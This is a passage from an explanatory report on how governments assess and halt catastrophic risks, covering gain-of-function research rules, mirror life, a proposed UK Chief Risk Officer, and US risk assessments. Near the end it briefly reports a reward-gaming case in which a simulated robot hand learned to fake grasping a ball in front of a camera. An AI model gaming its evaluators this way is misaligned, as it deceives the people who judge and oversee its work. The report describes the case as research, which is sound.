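Ron Fouchier, who led one of the ferret teams, objected that these infection rates came from other pathogens and from laboratories with weaker precautions. After accounting for his own laboratory's equipment, training and vaccinated staff, he estimated that it would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. Even if that pandemic killed 1.6 billion people, the expected toll would be about 0.05 deaths a year. A three-year pause at his laboratory would therefore prevent about 0.15 expected deaths on his figures, compared with 6,000 on Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure.

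Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed safety arguments can be applied to Fouchier's estimate. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that he overlooked something important, and that the lowest rival estimate is correct if he did. The risk is then at least 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his figure, and the expected toll is about two deaths a year. Fouchier's precautions are a good reason to think his laboratory is safer than average, but no laboratory has operated long enough to support a figure like his 33 billion years.

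The government commissioned an assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) describes the eight-month study, which assessed accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits separately. The firm compared modified viruses with natural ones to estimate how much the modification changed the risk. This comparison can identify which experiments add the most risk, even when nobody knows how often laboratory workers make mistakes. But a funder also needs to know the total risk to decide whether it is acceptable, and the comparison could not settle the dispute between Lipsitch and Fouchier.

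In *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, Klotz (2015), of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, so he covered only the chapter on accidents. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk*, two of Gryphon's own scientists, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017), later called for more fundamental research on laboratory safety. Biologists need records of glove failures, air filter failures and mistakes by tired people, like the failure records reactor engineers have.

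### Four projects in seven years

The rules that followed the pause changed the trigger and who applied it. The latest version is the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Rule | Research it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 pause | Work reasonably expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals | Agencies withhold funding, but their heads can exempt urgent work |
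| 2017 framework | Work reasonably expected to create a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people | A committee in the health department, whose refusal binds the NIH |
| 2024 policy | Similar work, including pathogens likely to cause only moderate disease | Reviewers at department level, above the funding agency |
| 2026 policy | Work that could make any biological agent more dangerous in one of seven ways and cause significant harm to society | Agencies may not fund it, and an independent body advises them on doubtful cases |

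The 2017 framework required researchers to show that the benefits justified the risks and that no safer method would answer the same question. The pathogen also had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. Epstein considers this the most important condition. If a pathogen would never arise outside the laboratory, the research protects people against a disease that only the research is likely to cause.

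Officials reviewed only four projects in the next seven years. They approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of a third, and refused the fourth. The small number surprised the officials who had written the policy. In a survey of American biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 respondents said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some of them may have misunderstood the definition, or a large amount of work may have escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

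The committee could review only proposals that the funding agency had already identified as dangerous. The NIH decided that neither the pause nor the framework covered a bat coronavirus project it was funding, partly carried out at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. It did require the work to stop if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original strain. After Covid-19 appeared in Wuhan, Senator Rand Paul accused the NIH of funding gain-of-function research there. Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the project, denied this. Epstein points out that they were using different definitions of the term. The NIH says the viruses in this project were too different genetically to have become the Covid-19 virus, and there is no definitive evidence on where that virus came from.

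Critics also complained that the reviews were largely secret and did not cover research without government funding (Zimmer and Mueller (2022)). The policy of May 2024 addressed some of their concerns. It merged several sets of rules, covered more pathogens, and ended exemptions for vaccine research and disease surveillance. Lipsitch gave it an A minus, although he was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller (2024)). Epstein was dismayed that it dropped the requirement that a pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. Agencies were due to apply the policy from 6 May 2025.

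### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It directed agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, but the replacement took more than fourteen months.

The NIH (2025) announced in June that it would end support for dangerous gain-of-function projects in "countries of concern" and in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the others. Staff at its infectious disease institute listed projects that might fit the definition, then removed those they judged to fall outside it. The NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, overruled them and ordered a pause on the full list, including the projects they had removed, according to an agency statement reprinted in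 OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*.

The NIH suspended more than 40 awards. The Treatment Action Group, an HIV and tuberculosis advocacy group, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them and reported that Memoli had flagged another 172 awards for potential suspension. Scientific organisations protested in a letter, the American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Leads Letter on Federal Biosecurity & Biosafety Policy*, that the NIH had stopped experiments that tuberculosis researchers had been doing safely for more than 40 years. Tuberculosis is dangerous, but it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic because it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it.

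The July 2026 policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A single independent body must review any project that might fit the definition before an agency can fund it. The body has 90 days to make a recommendation, and it may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that the rules do not apply to them. Scientists whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Those who break the rules can lose their grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

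Agencies had until mid-November to issue guidance to universities, and the suspensions stay in force until they have done so and the review system exists. In September the NIH still had 40 projects on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Some of the suspended projects studied antibodies against deadly viruses and did not use pathogens directly.

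Even some supporters of stricter control are uneasy. Lipsitch said that the ways officials might apply the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Both are possible because the policy bans the research outright but has a footnote that calls for weighing the possible benefits for medicines and vaccines against the harm. Officials could use the footnote to allow a great deal of research, or ignore it and allow very little.

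### Private and foreign laboratories

All these federal rules are enforced through funding. The 2026 policy goes further than its predecessors by requiring universities that receive federal funds for the life sciences to also check and report dangerous work paid for by others. It only encourages institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures, but those that don't may become ineligible for funding later. According to the policy itself, stopping all such research in the United States would take new legislation.

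Some laws already cover private laboratories. Federal rules on "select agents" restrict who can possess listed pathogens, regardless of who funds the research, and Epstein suggests adding enhanced pandemic pathogens to the list. A court might find the definition of those pathogens too vague, because scientists need to know in advance what the law forbids. In 2023, Florida banned research likely to create such pathogens within the state. In September 2024, a Senate committee approved a bill from Rand Paul that would have required a new board to approve risky federally funded research. The bill did not become law that year, and it too excluded privately funded research.

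American rules have even less effect abroad. The government can stop funding a foreign laboratory, but the laboratory may find another sponsor and continue under weaker supervision. The United States would then lose whatever influence its grant conditions gave it. In terms of the halting rule, withdrawing the money may reduce the danger only slightly.

### What the pauses cost

Virologists say the pauses did real damage. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes flu projects that officials froze in 2014 and later judged low-risk. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he had not proposed making a new virus. In 2017, biosafety officers at the University of Pittsburgh brought police to confiscate weakened flu viruses from Seema Lakdawala. She hired a lawyer and says the university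 eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says it followed proper procedures. Lakdawala now avoids some research that might matter for public health.

Reviews could also take so long that the research lost its value. One team applied to the NIH in February 2022 to study mutations that had already appeared in the Covid-19 virus. After hundreds of hours of paperwork, it learned in July 2024 that the review committee had rejected the application, partly because the results might no longer be useful.

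Supporters of the pauses doubt that the riskiest experiments bring large benefits. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led the other ferret team, says his work showed that countries should stockpile vaccines against bird flu, but Lipsitch thinks findings about one strain can mislead people about another. Before a drug-resistant flu spread around the world in the late 2000s, virologists had put one of its mutations into a common strain and found that it severely weakened the virus. Yet the same mutation later proved to be an advantage in nature. Lipsitch also argues that safer methods can answer many of the same questions.

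The strongest complaints concern research that the pauses should never have covered, such as work on seasonal flu in 2014 and tuberculosis in 2025. These complaints support a narrower definition of what triggers a pause and a fast review, but they do not show that halting the few most dangerous experiments was a mistake. The trigger seems to have worked badly, since officials reviewed four projects in seven years under one definition, then suspended more than 40 within a few months under another, although the underlying biology had hardly changed.

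### A warning about mirror life

Proteins, DNA and many other biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but scientists might be able to do so in 10 to 30 years (Glickstein 2026, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*).

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might escape the defences of people, animals and plants and cause widespread, lethal infections. Viruses and other natural enemies of bacteria might not be able to attack it either. The group wanted research towards mirror bacteria to stop, and funders to refuse to support it, unless convincing evidence showed that the bacteria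 would be safe. As with recombinant DNA, some of the scientists who gave the warning had been interested in doing the work themselves.

The idea has won wide support among scientists. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees with its title. Scientists discussed possible limits at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025. The American policy of July 2026 classed the creation of mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research, which made it ineligible for federal money. The 2024 policy probably would not have covered mirror organisms, because it applied to changing existing pathogens and reviving extinct ones, but not to creating entirely new ones. Epstein had proposed adding the word "novel" to close this gap.

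According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September 2026, and some scientists thought a ban premature. They were concerned partly about where a ban would begin. Single mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they might make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. But better tools for making them could also make a mirror cell easier to build. A ban on only the finished organism would disrupt little research today but might come too late, while a ban on the tools could block useful drugs.

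Nobody can test the whole warning without making the organism, but scientists can study how immune systems respond to mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. They have time to do this before anyone invests much in building a mirror cell. Another president could withdraw the American funding ban, as Trump replaced the 2024 policy. Even if mirror life is only ten years away, Americans will vote for a president at least twice before it arrives.

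## The proposal for a British Chief Risk Officer

The American pathogen rules cover a single kind of danger, but in Britain researchers and a parliamentary committee have proposed one official who would oversee extreme risks of every kind. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) set out the most detailed plan in *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach to UK Risk*. Ord, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. He wanted a Chief Risk Officer to make sure British ministers prepared for such dangers, including AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war.

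### Three lines of defence

In Ord's proposal, the first line of defence was the government departments that already dealt with each danger. He proposed eight small units inside them, covering AI, biological security, extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research on extreme risks, the government's own risk management, and international work. The AI unit would have had three civil servants in the business department. Their work might have included tracking progress in AI and bringing technical experts into government.

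The Chief Risk Officer and a supporting office form the second line, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute forms the third.

| Line | Task | Staff | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight units in departments | Manage the risks from day to day | 24 | £2.08 million |
| Chief Risk Officer and office | Oversee the departments | 11 | £1.00 million |
| National Extreme Risks Institute | Audit and advise from outside government | 13 | £1.02 million |

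Ord put the total at £4.12 million a year, slightly more than these rounded figures add up to. He wanted another £4.14 million a year for the first reforms, bringing the total to £8.26 million. More than half of the £4.14 million was for AI, including six experts to monitor its progress and sixteen new specialist posts across government. Most of the rest was for defence and cybersecurity. The total leaves out some of the most expensive ideas, such as free computing power for AI safety researchers and genetic sequencing of undiagnosed infections throughout the National Health Service. The new units would have had to work out what those would cost.

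The officer could assign each risk to a minister and hold that minister to account for the response. The officer would also check departments' plans, regularly test the country's vulnerability, and carry out the institute's recommendations. To protect the post from political pressure, Ord wanted the officer to report to both the Cabinet Secretary, Britain's most senior civil servant, and a committee chaired by the head of the institute. He did not specify a penalty for ministers who ignored the officer, so they would presumably have faced little more than embarrassment.

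None of these powers would have let the officer halt a technology. If the AI unit concluded that a new system was dangerous, the officer could have demanded a plan from the responsible minister but could not have suspended the project or kept the product off the market. A few of Ord's other recommendations come closer to doing so. For example, he suggested licences for amateur biology laboratories and looked ahead to a time when nobody could buy a DNA synthesis machine without a licence. The government or Parliament would have had to create these controls, and the officer would not have run them.

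*Three lines of defence*, an earlier version of the plan that Ord sent to a House of Lords committee, gave the job to a Deputy National Security Adviser. Ord also reported that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, roughly the institute's cost for five years. The money would have made the plan easier for the Treasury to accept, but it would also have raised a question about the institute's independence, since donors who care about extreme risks usually have firm opinions about which ones matter most.

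In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021), which presented a wider programme for British policy on extreme risks. Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* described the report's call for chief risk officers as its most important recommendation, ahead of a global treaty and spending a fixed share of national income on preparation.

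*Future Proof* put the cost of Covid-19 to Britain at more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. If a disaster on that scale happens once in 50 years on average, the expected loss is £6 billion a year. The £8.26 million plan would then pay for itself by preventing about one seven-hundredth of that loss. But its 48 officials cannot prevent a disaster by themselves. The calculation excludes measures they might recommend, such as vaccine stockpiles and spare hospital beds, which cost far more than the officials do.

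### What the national risk assessment missed

Britain's Cabinet Office, which coordinates other departments, already assesses risks to the country in a classified National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its likelihood and impact. One department then leads the planning for that risk.

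When Ord wrote, the classified assessment looked only two years ahead. Roger Hargreaves, who directed the Cabinet Office unit that compiled it, defended the short horizon because forecasts become more uncertain over longer periods. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, disagreed, telling the House of Lords committee that produced *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), "If you take a two-year outlook, you get the wrong answer." A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance each year has about a 2 per cent chance over two years but a 14 per cent chance over fifteen. The short horizon is even less suitable for a new technology, because it leaves out any danger that is five years away.

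The scoring had problems too. John Beddington, an earlier chief scientific adviser, objected that officials averaged the scores for different kinds of harm. Suppose there are five kinds, each scored from 1 to 5. A scenario that scores 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else averages 1.8, so it ranks below one that scores 2 for everything. The committee also found that estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, which makes an exact position on a chart misleading.

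The best-known mistake was officials' estimate in the 2017 register that an emerging infectious disease, such as a new coronavirus, might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100. For pandemic flu, they gave a range of 20,000 to 750,000 deaths. By the end of 2023, Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*.

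The public register covered the next five years and listed an emerging disease at four out of five for likelihood. Officials expected a new disease but badly underestimated how many people it could kill, and a longer horizon would not have corrected this error. Outside experts might have challenged the death estimate, but Hargreaves recalled an "absolute consensus" that the next pandemic would be flu, and an institute staffed by people who shared that view would have approved the same estimate.

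The government also had warnings it did not act on. In 2016 it rehearsed a flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans could not cope with a severe one. In another exercise that year, officials simulated a large outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus, and identified problems with quarantine, testing and protective equipment. The Lords committee found that the government had not put the central lessons of Cygnus into practice by the time Covid-19 arrived. No one formally audited departments' plans, and Hargreaves described his unit's approach as "carrot rather than stick". One witness said the education department had no specific policy for a pandemic.

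This is the failure that Ord's second line was best suited to correct. A Chief Risk Officer who read the Cygnus report in 2017 could have asked each minister every few months what had changed, without needing a better forecast.

When ash from an Icelandic volcano reached Europe in April 2010, authorities in 12 countries closed 300 airports, which cost airlines $1.7 billion. Officials had left volcanoes out of the register they published the month before, even though Iceland's erupt often. The committee considered the response excessive and blamed both the lack of preparation and the precautionary principle. An authority that has to decide what to halt before anyone has studied the danger can easily halt too much.

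### The model's record in banks

Ord took the three lines of defence from private companies, including banks. In a bank, the traders and lenders who take risks must also manage them. A risk department, usually under a chief risk officer, sets limits and monitors whether staff keep to them. Internal auditors check both groups. The chief risk officer often reports to both the chief executive and the chair of the board's risk committee, and Ord copied this arrangement.

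Many large banks were organised this way before the financial crisis of 2008, and several of them collapsed or needed a rescue. Paul Moore, former head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, said he lost his job a few years before the crisis because he had warned that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied that this was the reason. It had to be rescued in 2008. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them, and the division into lines had made it unclear who was responsible for what.

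Government has a similar imbalance, because a minister with a popular policy usually outranks an official who warns about something that may never happen. Ord tried to correct this by insisting that the officer be very senior and have vocal support from the Cabinet Secretary and politicians, but such support can disappear after an election or a reshuffle. His officer would also have had less power than many of the bankers who failed in 2008. A bank's risk department can often refuse a large loan or make traders reduce their positions, whereas the British officer could only ask for a better plan.

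In March 2008 a group of banking supervisors from several countries compared large financial firms. They found that firms with smaller losses had shared information about risks more widely, and that their senior managers had questioned that information. This supports Ord's idea of one person who sees every department's risks, so the crisis does not show that central risk officers are useless. The finding also suggests that results depend more on whether senior people listen than on the number of reporting lines.

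### The Lords committee and the government's reply

The Lords committee, which reported in December 2021, heard from 85 witnesses, some of whom wanted a minister for resilience. Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet minister, told the committee that such a minister would be "starved of funds" and powerless. He thought no minister of the necessary rank would ever tell the chancellor and prime minister to take money from a present problem and spend it on one that had not happened.

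The committee therefore recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the departments, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The office would set standards, audit departments against them and commission research. Ministers would sign annual reports for Parliament to debate. The Chief Risk Officer would judge the country's preparations, but the Cabinet Office would still produce the official risk assessment.

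This version combined Ord's second and third lines. One office would set the standards and decide whether departments had met them, with advice from a council of outside experts. The committee did not propose letting the officer assign risks to ministers. It defined extreme risks more broadly than Ord did, as events that cause widespread damage and could bring significant loss of life. Under that definition, the officer might spend most of the year on floods and power cuts. Ord had wanted someone mainly interested in extreme risks, and warned against choosing a person drawn to short-term emergencies.

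*Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer?* (Government Actuary's Department, April 2022) compared the Lords' proposal with one from the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. The Commons committee wanted someone to find problems that affect several departments and get them resolved, a role closer to Ord's second line. According to the paper, neither officer would manage any risk directly, and that responsibility would stay with accounting officers, the senior civil servants who answer to Parliament for each department's spending. The paper also listed decisions that an officer could not make for the country, such as how much resilience it wants and who should pay for it.

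The government had already replied a month earlier in the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). It accepted many of the committee's 30 recommendations and rejected two, neither of which concerned the proposed office. It put off a decision on the Chief Risk Officer until after a review of crisis management and the public inquiry into Covid-19. It said any change should avoid "unintentionally diminishing the accountability of those most responsible for managing risk".

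The committee had more success with the risk assessment. The government agreed to look up to five years ahead for some risks, use several scenarios where one was not enough, and update the assessment continuously. It refused to look more than two years ahead for many deliberate attacks, because it considered the uncertainty beyond that point unacceptable. The committee had asked for fifteen-year assessments of the most serious, unlikely and slow-moving risks, but the government promised only to assess slow-moving, or "chronic", risks separately with a different method.

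### What Britain built instead

Ministers strengthened the Cabinet Office but did not appoint a Chief Risk Officer. They created a Resilience Directorate for long-term preparation and a separate unit for emergencies, and appointed a Head of Resilience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience called the government's resilience framework a promising step, but thought it fell short of the "fundamental step change" needed.

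The Covid-19 inquiry, led by the former judge Heather Hallett, published its first report in July 2024. Hallett recommended that the government end the system of lead departments for emergencies that affect the whole country and create an independent statutory body to advise ministers on preparation. Her other recommendations, listed in Patient Safety Learning's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry Module 1* (2024), included regular use of outside red teams and a public report on preparedness at least every three years.

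Hallett called the independent body her most important recommendation. When the government replied in January 2025, ministers avoided committing to it, as Markson (2025), in *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, recounts. The UK Government (2025) described the arrangements it preferred:

| Proposal | What the government did |
|---|---|
| A Chief Risk Officer over all departments | A Head of Resilience in the Cabinet Office chairs a monthly board of officials |
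| An end to lead departments for the worst emergencies | Lead departments stay, and the Cabinet Office does more to monitor and support them |
| A single committee of senior ministers | The prime minister set one up in July 2024 |
| Assessment of long-term risks | The main assessment looks two to five years ahead, with slow-moving risks treated separately |

The Head of Resilience does some of what Ord wanted, but from inside the Cabinet Office, the department that advises the prime minister. The official can reach ministers quickly and knows what they are planning, but would find it much harder to criticise them publicly. The Cabinet Office has also written plans for individual catastrophic risks, with trigger points that show when an emergency is becoming catastrophic. Reaching a trigger point sets off a crisis response after something has gone wrong, but the plans do not stop a dangerous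 project beforehand.

The government listed AI among the country's chronic risks in the 2023 register, and in July 2025 it published a separate analysis of such risks. For AI, it went well beyond Ord's unit of three civil servants by founding what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, with far more money and staff than his whole plan. The institute was set up to test advanced models with their developers' cooperation, but the government did not give it the power to forbid a release.

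In March 2026 the UK Government responded to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's second report, on decision-making during the pandemic. The response recommended running a crisis through two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and described new plans for particular emergencies. The inquiry published its sixth report in October 2026, with four more to follow. If ministers still intend to wait for the whole inquiry before deciding on a Chief Risk Officer, they will not decide until those four are published.

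### Would one officer let ministers off?

If the officer assigns a danger to a minister and approves her plan, but the disaster happens anyway, the minister can say that the officer approved the plan, and the officer can reply that ministers controlled the money. The official who ran the risk unit can blame both of them. The banking commission described this blurring of responsibility, and it is the strongest argument for the government's caution.

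Ord's wording makes the problem worse. He gives the officer "overall responsibility for risk management across Government" and calls the post the single point of accountability, but leaves the daily work and most of the budget with departments. The officer could therefore be blamed for almost any failure in risk management, despite having little control over the work.

He and two colleagues later described the job more carefully. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, a statement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and its allies, compares the officer to a conductor, who does not play the solos. On this account, the officer would make ministers more accountable, because each risk would belong to a named minister from the start and someone would regularly ask what that minister had done about it. British regulators have applied a similar approach to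 banks since 2016. Banks must name the senior manager responsible for each main area, and the head of a lending business remains accountable for its loans even if the bank has a chief risk officer.

The government's objection also assumes that ministers were clearly accountable already. In July 2019 the government suspended the ministerial committee that had approved that year's risk assessment. Hargreaves could tell the Lords only that he was "pretty sure" departments had their secretaries of state sign off their parts of the assessment. The gaps in planning went unnoticed even though there was no Chief Risk Officer to whom anyone could shift responsibility.

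Ministers have remained responsible in other fields that have independent bodies. The Office for Budget Responsibility publishes economic forecasts, but the chancellor still has to defend the budget. The Climate Change Committee reports on the government's progress each year, and the law requires ministers to reply. A risk officer who audited plans and was entitled to a public reply would work in much the same way. In a January 2023 debate, Viscount Thurso, a member of the Lords committee, called for a chief risk officer and also for the prime minister and secretaries of state to take responsibility themselves (Parallel Parliament, *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, 2023).

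The objection is therefore much weaker against an auditor than against an officer with overall responsibility. It would be strongest against an officer who could halt a technology, because ministers could then fairly say that letting the work continue was the officer's decision.

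## Catastrophic-risk assessment in the United States government

Congress has twice passed a law requiring the federal government to look ahead for technological dangers. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), and in 2022 it ordered a government-wide assessment of catastrophic risks. The legal scholar Michael Livermore proposed in 2022 that the White House office that reviews new regulations should look for such risks too. None of the three plans included the power to halt a technology.

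### The Office of Technology Assessment

*The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) recounts that Congress wanted "early indications" of the good and bad effects of new technologies to use when writing laws. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the OTA. Most studies began with a committee's request. The staff recruited an outside panel for each study and usually took a year or two to finish it. They set out several policy options but did not recommend one, which helped them keep the trust of both parties.

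At its peak the office employed nearly 150 scientists. It produced about 750 reports on subjects such as medicine, defence and energy, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law (2026), which wants Congress to revive the office. A few of the reports dealt with catastrophes. In 1979 the staff examined four hypothetical nuclear attacks, from a strike on a single city to an all-out war. In 1988 they warned that the missile shield President Reagan wanted might well suffer a catastrophic software failure the first time it was used. In 1993 they calculated that an aircraft spraying 100 kilograms of anthrax spores over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending on the weather. That range is an estimate of L, the size of the loss in the halting rule, but the staff did not estimate the probability of the attack.

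Congress did not have to pass a law or even hold a hearing in response to the office's findings. The office also did not monitor continuously for dangers. Its board and director could start studies themselves, but a danger could easily go unexamined if no committee was interested in it.

### Closure and partial replacements

Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising a smaller government. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, by the Office of Technology Assessment, quotes a Senate Republican committee's view that much of the office's work "could probably be picked up by the Congressional Research Service". Critics also complained that the office's reports often arrived too late to affect votes, and some conservatives still resented its studies of missile defence.

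The Office of Technology Assessment cost only about $22 million a year. The plan to close it was part of a package that would also have abolished the Department of Commerce and cut NASA's budget, according to FYI, a science policy news service. One report at the time called the office "the sacrificial lamb of the legislative branch". Congress probably wanted to show that it would cut its own spending too, and a small agency with few voters supporting it was an easy choice. The office closed in September 1995.

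No other body took over all of the OTA's work. The Congressional Research Service mainly answers questions from members of Congress and summarises existing knowledge. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) began pilot technology assessments in 2002. Sargent's history of the OTA, written for the Research Service, lists 16 GAO technology assessments between then and 2019, or about one a year. In 2019 the GAO set up a science and technology team and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

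Two members of Congress who wanted to revive the OTA wrote that "CRS summarizes, GAO evaluates, and the OTA anticipates" (CRS is the Congressional Research Service). The American Physical Society reported the remark, along with the House Appropriations Committee's similar view that the GAO's structure and culture limited its ability to do the OTA's work. An auditor compares what an agency has done with what it was supposed to do, and cannot make that comparison for a technology that does not exist yet.

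In a 2019 article, the GAO called AI with broad reasoning abilities highly unlikely in the foreseeable future. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Congress Needs Foresight on Future AI Risks* (2022) pointed to newer forecasts that gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2055, and asked Congress to have the GAO study AI's catastrophic risks. Progress since then has made the GAO's 2019 view look badly mistaken.

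Supporters have tried repeatedly to bring back the OTA. Representative Rush Holt failed to secure $20 million a year for it in 2001 and $30 million in 2004. A House committee approved $6 million in 2019 (Behrens 2019, *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*), but the office did not reopen. In 2025, 34 representatives requested the same amount. That June a House committee voted to cut the GAO's budget by 49 per cent, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*. Congress rejected the cut in the final budget but did not revive the OTA.

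A more modest plan is still under discussion. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, which had studied the question for Congress, recommended strengthening the two existing agencies and appointing a science and technology adviser for Congress. The Congressional Research Service notes that the academy did not evaluate reviving the OTA, because Congress had already spent years building up the GAO. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill, would make the GAO's technology team permanent and expand its scanning for new technologies. The commission's *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would create the adviser's office. Lobbyists, companies and outside groups currently supply much of the expertise, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes, and some of them have a financial interest in how dangerous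 Congress thinks a technology is.

### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, instead wanted the executive branch to assess the worst dangers together and prepare for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats* supported their bill by comparing the $65 billion that the White House wanted for preventing the next pandemic with the cost of Covid-19 to the United States, which it put at more than $16 trillion. On those figures, the spending would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by just 0.4 percentage points.

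Congress passed a version of the bill in December 2022 as part of a large defence act. The law, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate the assessment. They must work with senior officials from sixteen named departments and offices, including the Pentagon, NASA and the Treasury. The first report was due within a year, and another is due every ten years after that.

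Each report must include expert estimates of the total catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences. The Act limits existential risk to human extinction. Each report must also include estimates of the risk from each of the most worrying threats, "where reasonably feasible and credible", and a forecast of whether the danger will grow over the next decade.

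FEMA must then add to its emergency plans a strategy for feeding and protecting survivors. The strategy must assume that power, transport and hospitals have failed, that state governments have largely stopped working, and that the armed forces can give little help. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of adding it to the plans, and the Secretary must report the results to Congress.

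Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary gains no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports, and even an alarming estimate does not trigger any restrictions.

### What RAND found

Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation. RAND announced the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), at the end of October 2024, ten months after the legal deadline.

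The researchers searched scientific databases for unclassified studies of six hazards and summarised what they found. They considered four kinds of harm: deaths, damage to ecosystems, social instability and the loss of human capabilities. They concluded that the overall danger had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Expected change over ten years |
|---|---|---|
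| Asteroids and comets | One that could destroy a city about every 100 years, and one that could devastate the world about every 10 million | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One eruption about every 15,000 years | Constant |
| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to more than 80 per cent | Rising |
| Climate change | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Rising |
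| Pandemics | No overall figure | Rising |
| AI | No figure of their own | Rising, by an uncertain amount |

Willis and colleagues thought that asteroids and supervolcanoes were the only hazards with good enough evidence to reliably assess the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Over the 30 years Congress asked about, their figures imply a chance of about 0.2 per cent for a supervolcanic eruption and about 3 in a million for the largest asteroid impacts. They gave no total for all six hazards, although the law requires one and has no exception for difficulty.

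The evidence on AI risk was some of the weakest. Willis and colleagues treated AI mainly as something that could make other disasters more likely, because software can't itself explode or infect anyone. A criminal might use it to help design a virus, or a faulty warning system might lead a president to believe that enemy missiles were on their way. They also described how a system can satisfy its instructions without doing what people wanted. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated robot hand whenever a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball.

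The 2024 assessment found "no compelling evidence" that AI could take control from humanity within 30 years. It also cited surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome at 5 per cent in 2016 and 2022, and 2 per cent in a similar survey in 2019. The surveys don't contradict the finding, because they had no 30-year limit. But a lack of compelling evidence for a danger is only weak reassurance if there is also little evidence against it. AI has also advanced very quickly since 2024, and the law does not require another assessment until December 2033.

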